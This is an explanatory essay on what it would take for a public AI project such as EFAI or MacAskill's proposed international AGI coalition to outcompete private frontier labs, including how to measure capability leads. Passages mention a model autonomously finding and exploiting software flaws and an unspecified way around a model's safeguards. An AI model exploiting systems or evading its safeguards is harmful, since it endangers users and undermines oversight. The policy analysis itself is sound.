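# What it would mean for a public AI project to outcompete private frontier labs

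## Public AI projects and the private labs they would face

In a public AI project, one or more governments fund and direct the development of AI models, alone or with companies. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build nearly all the most capable models today, mostly with their own and their investors' money. For several years, politicians, researchers and think tanks have proposed public alternatives for reasons including safety, open science and independence from foreign suppliers. Some of the proposals also assume that a public project could outcompete the private companies, or even lead them to stop building frontier models.

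### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. It first secures tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors (GPUs, originally graphics chips) and a very large collection of text, code and images. It then trains a model on that data by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts the data well. A second stage of training uses worked examples and rewards for good answers to teach the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Staff test the model and often use it internally before outsiders can.

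After releasing a model, most labs sell chatbot subscriptions and access to a programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests and for which those companies pay by the amount of text processed. This income and money from investors help pay for the next model.

The most relevant work here is frontier training, which means training a new general model that the developer intends to match or exceed the best existing one. Adapting someone else's model for use in hospitals does not count, nor does training a small, cheap model for phones. A trailing lab does frontier training because it keeps trying to catch up, even though its best model is behind the leader's. The capability lead is the distance between two developers' best models, stated in months where possible. Customers do not always see that distance, because a developer may hold back a finished model for testing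 or for its own use. The release delay is the time between a developer having a model and outsiders being able to use it.

A lab pays to train a model once, before it brings in any revenue, and pays to run the model every time someone uses it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model costs €1 billion to train and €1 to run for every million words, and that customers buy a billion million-word batches before a newer model replaces it. A company has to charge €2 a batch to break even, and more if it wants to finance a successor. A government that has written off the training cost can charge €1. This is release at cost, which means offering a model at the price of running it, without recovering the cost of training.

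Publishing open weights goes further than releasing a model at cost. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone may download and run them. Competing hosts can then push the price down towards the running cost. The developer can no longer decide who uses the model or take it back, whereas a project that releases at cost keeps that control. Private labs also publish open weights, but a developer that needs no return on its training bill can do so more easily.

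### The main proposals

The largest group of proposals is called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have funded jointly since the 1950s. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the phrase for a single civilian project in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has designed such an institution for Europe and its partners and puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. So many others have used the name that the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued the proposals.

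The label "CERN for AI" is used loosely, which matters a good deal for the question of competition. In 2021 Jörg Bienert, then head of the German AI Association, called for a European CERN for AI because he was worried about dependence on American models, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. When the European Commission (2025) announced money for four "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, its president Ursula von der Leyen described the scheme as "akin to a CERN for AI". But a gigafactory only supplies computing power to scientists and companies, some of which may be private labs, whereas Brundage's project would develop AI itself.

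Other proposals are based on other institutions. "Airbus for AI" is named after the aircraft maker that European governments backed against the dominant American manufacturers, and the comparison suggests a joint venture whose products have to sell. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as people at all mental work) before China does. The commission wanted long contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, so the American labs would be this programme's suppliers more than its rivals. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated how large a training run such a national project could mount. The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched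 a coalition of countries modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide communications satellite system.

### The European Future AI Initiative

One public project has moved slightly beyond the proposal stage. On 2 December 2026, at a summit in Paris, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, acting with the European Commission, and describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment.

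Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that the French presidency values the resources for the laboratory's first phase at more than €1 billion, not all of it cash. It says private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The founding partners include the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Their contribution combines funding, computing time and engineering help. Nobody has published how much money the laboratory will receive. In Poland, Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* puts the pledge at over €800 million and credits it to AMD and Schwarz Digits alone.

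The governments are still studying whether to reserve 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines, and none has yet promised to do so. A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour. At an illustrative rental price of €2 an hour, that time would be worth €200 million a year, somewhat more than the private pledge, which averages €160 million a year, so it may be the most valuable part of the package.

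Under the EFAI plan, a consortium of states would hold the computing capacity and own a separate laboratory, a non-profit company that would hire researchers, pick projects and divide the computing time among them. Because governments would own the body that directs the work, EFAI is a public AI project in the sense used here, even if most of the announced money is private. Neither the consortium nor the laboratory exists yet, and the laboratory has no director. The organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

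EFAI looks like the successor to the European Frontier AI Initiative, a scheme with the same initials that France, Germany and the Commission announced earlier. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes that scheme as a public-private non-profit that would "develop models that push the frontiers of AI" and launch in the first quarter of 2026. If the two are the same project, research will begin more than a year after that planned launch.

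According to the fuller accounts of its launch, the initiative does not claim to compete with chatbots. Libnanews lists models of the physical world (systems that predict how a scene will change after an action), new training methods, simulation, and tools to speed up scientific research. Super Express also reports that the laboratory will work on technology beyond large language models, which today's chatbots run on. The earlier scheme had similar research priorities. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* mentions physical AI, world models and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). EFAI's stated purpose is to finance work that is too large for a university team and too far from a product for most investors, which would put the laboratory in the areas where private labs have the least reason to work.

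Other descriptions sound more combative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models that should reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The OECD's AI policy database entry *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) also says the Commission's initiative aims to reduce reliance on foreign models. At the Paris summit, French president Emmanuel Macron said that Europe could win the race and wanted to, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. But Macron was speaking at the end of a meeting about much more than EFAI. Two private companies, the French lab Mistral AI and the chip-equipment maker ASML, made the pledge there that came closest to the chatbot business, promising European computing capacity for state-of-the-art models.

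Reducing reliance on American labs is also a more modest aim than outcompeting them. A European ministry that wants a supplier it can trust needs only a model good enough for its purposes, even if the American labs stay well ahead.

CFG sees the distance from the market as a strength. It argues that a non-profit escapes the pressure to "release or perish" and can try research directions that companies neglect. It also notes the plan to hand over successful ventures once private investors can take them on. This is a reasonable case for funding such a laboratory as a complement to private labs, since a project that hands its successes to private investors is not trying to drive them out.

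### How the sums compare

About 11,400 processors running continuously would supply 100 million GPU-hours a year. That is an enormous allowance for a university group but small beside the EU's own plans. Each gigafactory is to hold around 100,000 advanced chips, according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, so EFAI's share equals about a ninth of one site. European Interest adds that a gigafactory would be roughly four times the size of the EU's existing AI computing centres, known as AI factories, which implies about 25,000 chips in each centre.

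The laboratory could save its hours for one big experiment instead of spreading them evenly. On 25,000 processors, the whole year's allowance would last about five and a half months. That only works if the states offer enough machines in one place, or at least machines that can work closely together. Libnanews rightly calls this a condition for the most demanding experiments, and the states have not said which sites will take part. Eleven thousand processors scattered over seven countries could support many medium-sized projects but would be of little use for frontier training.

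EFAI compares less favorably with the private labs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If each processor draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking (the figure varies with the chip), EFAI's 11,400 processors would need about 23 megawatts, or about a fortieth of Colossus 2's capacity.

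The spending gap is similarly large. Early in 2025, The Decoder compared Europe's plans with the nearly $320 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected to invest that year. The four companies spent about $410 billion. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about $2 billion a day, so the announced resources of EFAI's first phase, a little over €1 billion, equal less than one day of that spending.

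This comparison overstates the private side's advantage, because the capital spending also pays for data centres that serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and much of the AI capacity is used to run finished models. But even if only a tenth of the spending supported frontier training, one year of that tenth would be around sixty times everything announced for EFAI's first phase. The CFG design for a CERN for AI is much larger, at roughly €10–12 billion a year. That is still a small fraction of what the four companies spend together, but the project would not need to match their combined spending to match a single lab.

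A fixed budget also covers less frontier development each year as costs rise. CFG, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, expects that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training, and it puts the growth in the cost of developing a frontier model at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, if a frontier model cost €1 billion to develop in 2027, its equivalent in 2029 would cost about €12 billion. The growth may well slow before then. Even so, EFAI's private pledge of €800 million has to last five years, and on these figures all of it would not cover one frontier model in the first year.

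EFAI could still be a good use of money. The laboratory could produce an important advance in models of the physical world, and European companies could build on it, even if OpenAI and Google lost no customers. A much larger project might train the best model in the world and keep it from the public, or give away a slightly worse one that millions of people use. In either case, every private lab might continue training models. What, then, would a public project have to achieve to count as having outcompeted these firms?

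## Deciding which kind of outcompeting a project needs

For a public project, outcompeting the private labs could mean building the most capable models, attracting most of the labs' users, or leading the labs to give up frontier training. A government has to say which one it wants before anyone can judge whether the project has succeeded.

### The three outcomes

A public project holds the capability lead when its best model is more capable than every private lab's best model, including models the labs have finished but not released. Outsiders can only estimate how good those unreleased models are. Labs sometimes overtake one another for a few weeks, so the goal should also include a minimum lead in months and how long the project must keep it.

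The project wins the market when people and organisations use its models for more work than all the private labs' models combined. This includes use of the project's open-weight model on other companies' servers. Revenue would be a misleading measure, because a project that gave its model away could attract nearly all the users and earn nothing.

A lab exits when it gives up frontier training for good, even if the company stays in business. Google could exit and still run its search engine on older models or on someone else's. Private labs have stopped frontier training only when all of them have exited. If one exits and four carry on, the project has fewer rivals but has not achieved this outcome.

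All three definitions depend on which labs count as rivals. A European project might overtake every American lab and still trail a Chinese one, which would be good enough for some purposes but not for others.

### Why one outcome does not bring another

In April 2026 almost nobody could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said beat every other model on a range of coding tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff had been using an early version since 24 February and had found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release largely for that reason, although its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

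Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners and said that over 40 other organisations would also get access. All of them could use the model, but only for cybersecurity. Google, a direct competitor, was one of the partners and so had access, while Anthropic's ordinary customers did not. Anthropic later wrote that a general release of models at this level would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

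A public project in this position would have a capability lead but almost no market, unless it also offered a weaker model, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's lead also didn't persuade its rivals to stop training. The Cyprus Mail reports that in late June, less than three months after the announcement, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol and called it competitive with Mythos Preview on a cybersecurity test. That is OpenAI's own claim about a single test, but the preview shows that OpenAI had kept training.

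Cheap open-weight models show the opposite case. Several Chinese companies publish models that trail the best American ones but still attract many users, because many jobs, such as sorting invoices or translating manuals, don't need the best model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the leading labs are wrong to bet that whoever has the most capable model will capture most of the value, partly because customers can switch providers instantly. If they are right, a public project could win users quickly with a model that is merely good and cheap, but lose them just as quickly to the next such model. Meanwhile, private labs could keep selling better models to customers who need them and use the proceeds to fund more training.

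A private model can also disappear from the market even if no competitor has beaten it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic employees, and the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could already do what the demonstration of this method had shown.

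According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. OpenAI had also held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that officials were now choosing which organisations could use the two labs' newest models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary.

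If a public model had been on sale during those 18 days in June, its share of use might have jumped, and its managers could have called that a success even though the model had not improved. The order did not end Anthropic's frontier training either. By October the company was offering security professionals a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

### Exit by competition and exit by law

A lab exits by competition when its managers or investors decide that further frontier training is not worth the money because a rival's models are too far ahead or too cheap. It exits by law when a government forbids the training. A lab that would resume training if the government withdrew its rules has not been outcompeted.

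Governments can also stop a lab without banning its work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies and facilities. A president might use it to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. The labs would remain private, and no statute would forbid them to train. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

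The kind of exit a government can hope for depends mostly on where the labs are. The United States could stop its own labs by law, even if its public project had built nothing. A European government has no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic. It could restrict their sales in Europe, but they could keep funding their training with income from elsewhere. To make them exit, a European project would have to make frontier training a bad investment worldwide. That is much harder than passing a law, and the exit might not last, because investors would have a reason to return if the project lost its funding or fell behind.

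### What each purpose requires

Proposals for public AI projects have four main purposes. The table gives the weakest outcome that would serve each one, and when the project would have to do more.

| Purpose | Weakest outcome that serves it | When the project needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Time to slow down at dangerous points | A capability lead over every other developer, longer than the planned pause | If the danger arises whoever builds the model, all the others have to stop too |
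| Affordable access | None of the three: a good enough model at running cost, with enough computing capacity to meet demand | If people need the best model at that price, the project has to lead and release promptly |
| National independence | None of the three: a model good enough for essential services, on machines the country controls | If the country fears a rival's military or cyber systems, it needs to match or lead that rival |
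| A check on private power | None of the three: one fully open model near the frontier | If the power comes from owning the best model, the project has to lead |

Only the first purpose needs any of the three outcomes in its basic form, and the lead it needs is larger than it may first appear. Suppose a project is six months ahead and stops for four months to study a worrying model. If its rivals keep working at their old pace, the project restarts two months ahead and would lose its lead if it paused for that long again. The lead must also cover foreign and state-run developers, since the project's leaders will probably refuse to pause if that would let a hostile government overtake them. A lead only gives the project time before trailing labs reach the same dangerous capability. That time is useful if the project can find and share a defence before they do. If there is no defence, the other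 developers have to stop as well.

Affordable access is easier to achieve, and a project could provide it even with a small share of the market. If private labs cut their prices to keep customers from switching, those customers benefit even though they never use the public model. A government that judged the project by market share alone would miss this benefit.

The June order shows why a country might want independence. It was aimed at foreigners, so a ministry in Warsaw that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it that evening. But Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a Polish model no better than those would have made little difference that month. Such a Polish model would matter if a later order covered every American model, but only if Poland could run it on machines beyond the reach of a foreign government.

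The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, has published a plan for checking private power without beating the labs. In *Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) worry that a few companies control both the best models and the data centres behind them. They want public policy to ensure that at least one large, fully open-source model, which they call a "capstone", always comes close to the best private ones. They also want smaller, specialised models alongside it. Their definition of fully open source requires the developer to publish not only the weights but also the training code, data and documentation under free licences. They say the aim is to build lasting open-source capacity "rather than simply competing with commercial labs".

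This goal suits its purpose well. If a private lab raises its prices or changes its terms, users can move to the open model, and researchers can study a system of roughly the same ability. The goal does less to address the companies' control of data centres. Sieker and colleagues rank OLMo, a fully open model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as less public than Spain's Alia, because OLMo relies on commercial computing and Alia uses public machines. A government that adopts their goal would also need to define "close" numerically, for example as no more than six months behind.

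Even staying close to the frontier may be expensive. A co-author of a "CERN for AI" proposal, commenting under Garicano and Saa-Requejo's article, reports having moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the frontier labs. The commenter also doubts strategies that rely on open models, because Chinese ones appear to be falling further behind when outsiders test them. The commenter is unsure how much of this is due to a shortage of computing power, and thinks Europe should build more of it in any case. One comment is weak evidence of what other supporters of a CERN for AI now think. But if Chinese open models are falling further behind, a public project could not stay near the frontier by adapting models that others give away. It would have to pay for something close to frontier training itself, even if it aimed only to stay close to the labs.

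### MacAskill's plan for a monopoly

William MacAskill wants much more than a model near the frontier. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he proposes that a US-led coalition develop AGI. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan a tentative best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong.

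MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly, either de facto, because nobody else can keep up, or de jure, because the law stops others from trying. He values the monopoly mainly because it would let the developers slow down while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country who wants to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model would need the project's approval and would have to accept inspections to verify that the model is not learning to automate AI research.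 Other countries that respect the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to the project's models. The members would exclude countries that do not respect it from all trade in AI.

The project would also pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a rival's spending would take about ten and a half months to triple and about 22 months to grow tenfold, which gives a rough idea of how far ahead the project would be in spending. Its capability lead could be shorter, because a rival with better methods gets more out of each euro.

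Even with a ban on other labs, the project would have reason to pay for larger runs, because the ban binds only those who accept it. MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and if China stayed out, the project would have to outpace Chinese developers. A larger run would also leave the project ahead if a member cheated or the treaty collapsed. MacAskill also expects larger runs to make companies want to work on the project.

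The larger runs therefore serve mainly as insurance in case the ban has gaps. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times as large would cost $10 trillion, and he admits that even the smaller sum may be politically difficult. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. He accepts this because he would rather have AGI early under developers who can stop than later under developers who can't. If everyone obeyed the ban, though, the project could go slowly from the start with runs of ordinary size, and larger runs would mostly hasten the dangerous moment that the monopoly is supposed to make manageable.

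Under this plan the labs might keep their work, because the project would hire one or more companies to do the development. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. Their researchers might train the next model in the same offices, but the project would pay for it and own it. The labs would no longer train frontier models for themselves, which is the kind of exit that matters here, but it would be odd to say that the project had outcompeted companies it had hired.

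The labs would still compete for the contract, and a lab that lost would have no other legal way to do frontier training. A government that wants to have alternatives would have good reason to hire at least two labs, which could try rival approaches within the project. If it hired only one, that lab could gain a lot of bargaining power, because nobody else would have recent experience of training frontier models.

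MacAskill's plan also gives countries outside the United States a reason to start a public project even if they do not expect it to win. He lists an "Airbus for AGI" and withholding chip-making equipment among the threats that other democracies could use to bring Washington into a joint project. For that purpose, the European project would only need to be good enough for American negotiators to take it seriously.

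### The case against seeking exit

Exit is the only one of the three outcomes that removes the alternatives. If a public project leads and the private labs carry on, people who distrust its model can use another one, and the public can see whether the project is slower or more careless than its rivals. A complete exit removes both checks.

Forethought lists concentrated power and reduced innovation as the main drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. MacAskill's main reasons for hesitating also include bureaucracy and bad decisions. According to another note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improves fast enough. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, writes that a careless government project might harm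 national security more than leaving development to companies would.

MacAskill replies that the realistic alternatives also concentrate power, since a single company or government could reach AGI first, with nobody else having a vote. His design would therefore divide control. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. If technically possible, each founder would also hold only part of the encrypted model weights.

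The voting rules would constrain the United States less than they appear to. It would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone and to block major decisions, which need two-thirds. The draft treaty counts enforcing its rules as a major decision, so the United States could veto action against itself. Pausing a training run is not listed as a major decision. Unless the safety policy that members are to agree on says otherwise, the United States alone could decide whether the project slows down, and slowing down is the main reason for having a monopoly. The other members would have to rely on the kill switches and the divided weights, which nobody has tested in a dispute between governments.

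The ban could be narrow, which would leave room for innovation. The Forethought series includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies could then keep training large models for many other purposes. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically feasible, and Mythos Preview gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at breaking into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and a model that is good at both will probably also be useful for AI research. Coding is also one of the main things customers pay the labs for, so an effective ban might cost the labs much of their business.

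These objections are serious for a project that needs a monopoly to slow down. They hardly affect one that aims at cheap access, independence or a check on the labs, because those aims usually don't require any lab to stop training.

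## Measuring a capability lead

Before its project starts, a government that wants it to hold a capability lead must decide which tests to use, how to convert a gap in scores into months, what to assume about models the private labs have not released, and how large the lead must be and how long it must last. Each of these decisions can change who counts as ahead, so it is safer to make them before anyone knows the results.

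The tests used to measure a lead should match the project's purpose, because different models can lead on different tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and it came first on a coding benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) with 69.9%, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on a benchmark of business workflows. A project meant to match a rival's cyber systems needs cyber tests, while one that wants a general lead needs a measure that combines many benchmarks.

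### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI publishes the most useful measure of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and adapts a technique used in educational testing to compare students who took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch runs the index independently, but a government should know that a likely rival helped design the method.

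As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the institute estimates three kinds of number together: the capability of each model, the difficulty of each benchmark, and a slope for each benchmark. They are linked by this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, so a gap in raw percentages is a poor measure of the size of a lead.

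A benchmark can't separate models that all score near 100% or all score near zero. Epoch only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It publishes a 90% interval around most other scores.

An online essay, *General capability*, objects that the size of an index point depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. This is a good reason not to state a goal in points. Months are easier to interpret, although converting points to months requires its own assumptions.

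### Converting points into months

The simplest way to express a lead in time is to divide the gap in scores by the rate at which the top score rises. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, a lead of 1.7 months (2 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15 points a year gives 1.6 months.

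The number of months a lead represents depends on the rate of progress. Epoch estimates that the earlier trend, for models without this kind of reasoning, was 6 points a year. At that rate, the same 2 points would have equaled four months. A government should recalculate the rate each time it checks the lead.

Any measure of a lead also has to allow for error. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points either way is about two and a half months of progress. Epoch's tables also differ on which model led that month: in one edition OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5, and in a later one it is 0.8 points behind. The scores for the same models shifted because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds results.

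Another method is to find the date when the leader first had a better model than the trailing developer's current best. This only requires the index to rank models correctly, so it avoids the objection about the size of a point. Epoch AI used a version of it to compare open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the older model's. The average gap was 8 points, which the first method converts to almost seven months. Because the length of the lead depends on the method, the goal has to specify which one to use.

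The lag also changes abruptly. On 15 July 2026 the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and by the strict calendar rule it was about eight months behind. The next day another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to a little over four months. A project that checks its lead once a year could get either result depending on the date, so quarterly checks are better.

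### How short leads have been

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of these leads.

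Later results from another index look similar. On 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead and lost it to Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Three companies had held or shared first place in about ten weeks.

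These figures understate how long a developer leads, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. In Epoch's table, OpenAI had the best model from September 2024 to late March 2025, from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 to June 2026. Each period lasted six or seven months, and Google led for only two or three weeks each time between them. A public project could also hold a lead through a series of models.

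The size of a lead is a poor predictor of how long it will last. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the model was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other developer, equivalent to more than six months of progress at the current rate. That was the largest margin of any new leader between September 2024 and June 2026. Five weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was only 3 points behind.

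Chinese developers have usually been slower than that. Epoch AI found that since 2023 their models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A European project that caught up with the American labs would probably have already passed the Chinese ones.

### How test conditions change the answer

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with one that included features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. ARC Prize rightly uses the 62.7% to compare models, but a government that wants to know what a rival can do should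 also look at the 99.9%, since OpenAI is free to use its own software.

Changing the mix of tests can have the same effect. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within a week around Astra's release. Before the revisions, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 points to 61. The company then dropped a test on which models had reached the ceiling, added new ones and gave more weight to tests with secret questions. Fable's lead shrank to 57 against 55, and then the models tied at 53. The revisions were sensible, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. But a public project with a bonus tied to that index would have gained or lost the bonus without anyone improving a model.

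A model's measured lead can also depend on how much computing power it uses per question. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum setting, and that one setting lower, the top models are all tied at 62. A government should therefore set a computing budget per task or compare the models at several budgets.

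Private models sometimes refuse a task for safety reasons or pass it to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened to Claude Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. Evaluators had to decide whether they were measuring the model or the product. In November OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that a fallback model had handled. Refusals should count when comparing products but not when measuring a capability lead, because the lab can switch the safeguards off for its own staff.

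Some tests can't measure a lead once models become too capable for them. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The best horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a model with a horizon of eight hours is roughly four months ahead of one with four. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Once two developers pass that point, the measure can't show which one leads, or by how much. A public project that expects to compete in two or three years should fund harder tests now.

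### Models that labs have not released

On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost 6 points higher than the best model anyone else had on sale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That converts to a lead of five months, or two and a half by the calendar. But most of this lead probably never existed. Anthropic's staff had been using an early Mythos Preview, which Epoch's list of leading models omits, since February. On 9 June, 47 days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which matched or slightly surpassed GPT-5.5 Pro.

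A public project would know its own unreleased models but could see only its rivals' released ones, so its managers could easily compare the two and announce a lead. If outsiders can't inspect the labs, the project should allow for models the labs may be holding back. About three and a half months passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the sale of Fable 5 to the public. If that delay is typical, a project that is three months ahead of the released models may not be ahead. This is only one case, though, and a lab with a reason to hide its progress could wait much longer.

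Outsiders can sometimes see signs of a hidden model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using that model to look for flaws. Such signs may suggest that somebody has a strong model, but they don't measure how strong it is.

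A government with authority over the labs can require them to let evaluators test their internal models. Evaluators would have to run the same tests on every model rather than rely on the labs' own scores. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute, Anthropic has its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its results are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Evaluators would also need a version without the public safeguards, because Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations, and only the more restricted one is generally available. A European government would find such a requirement hard to enforce against American companies and would usually have to rely on the allowance.

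### Choosing the length of the lead

The minimum lead has to cover the error in the scores, the models that rivals may be holding back, and the time the project needs for its purpose. If a project wants to be able to pause for two months, adding two and a half months for error and three and a half for unreleased models gives a target of eight months, or a little over 9 points. Adding the full amounts is cautious, since the worst cases won't always coincide. Inspecting the labs' internal models would be very valuable to the project because it would lower the target to four and a half months.

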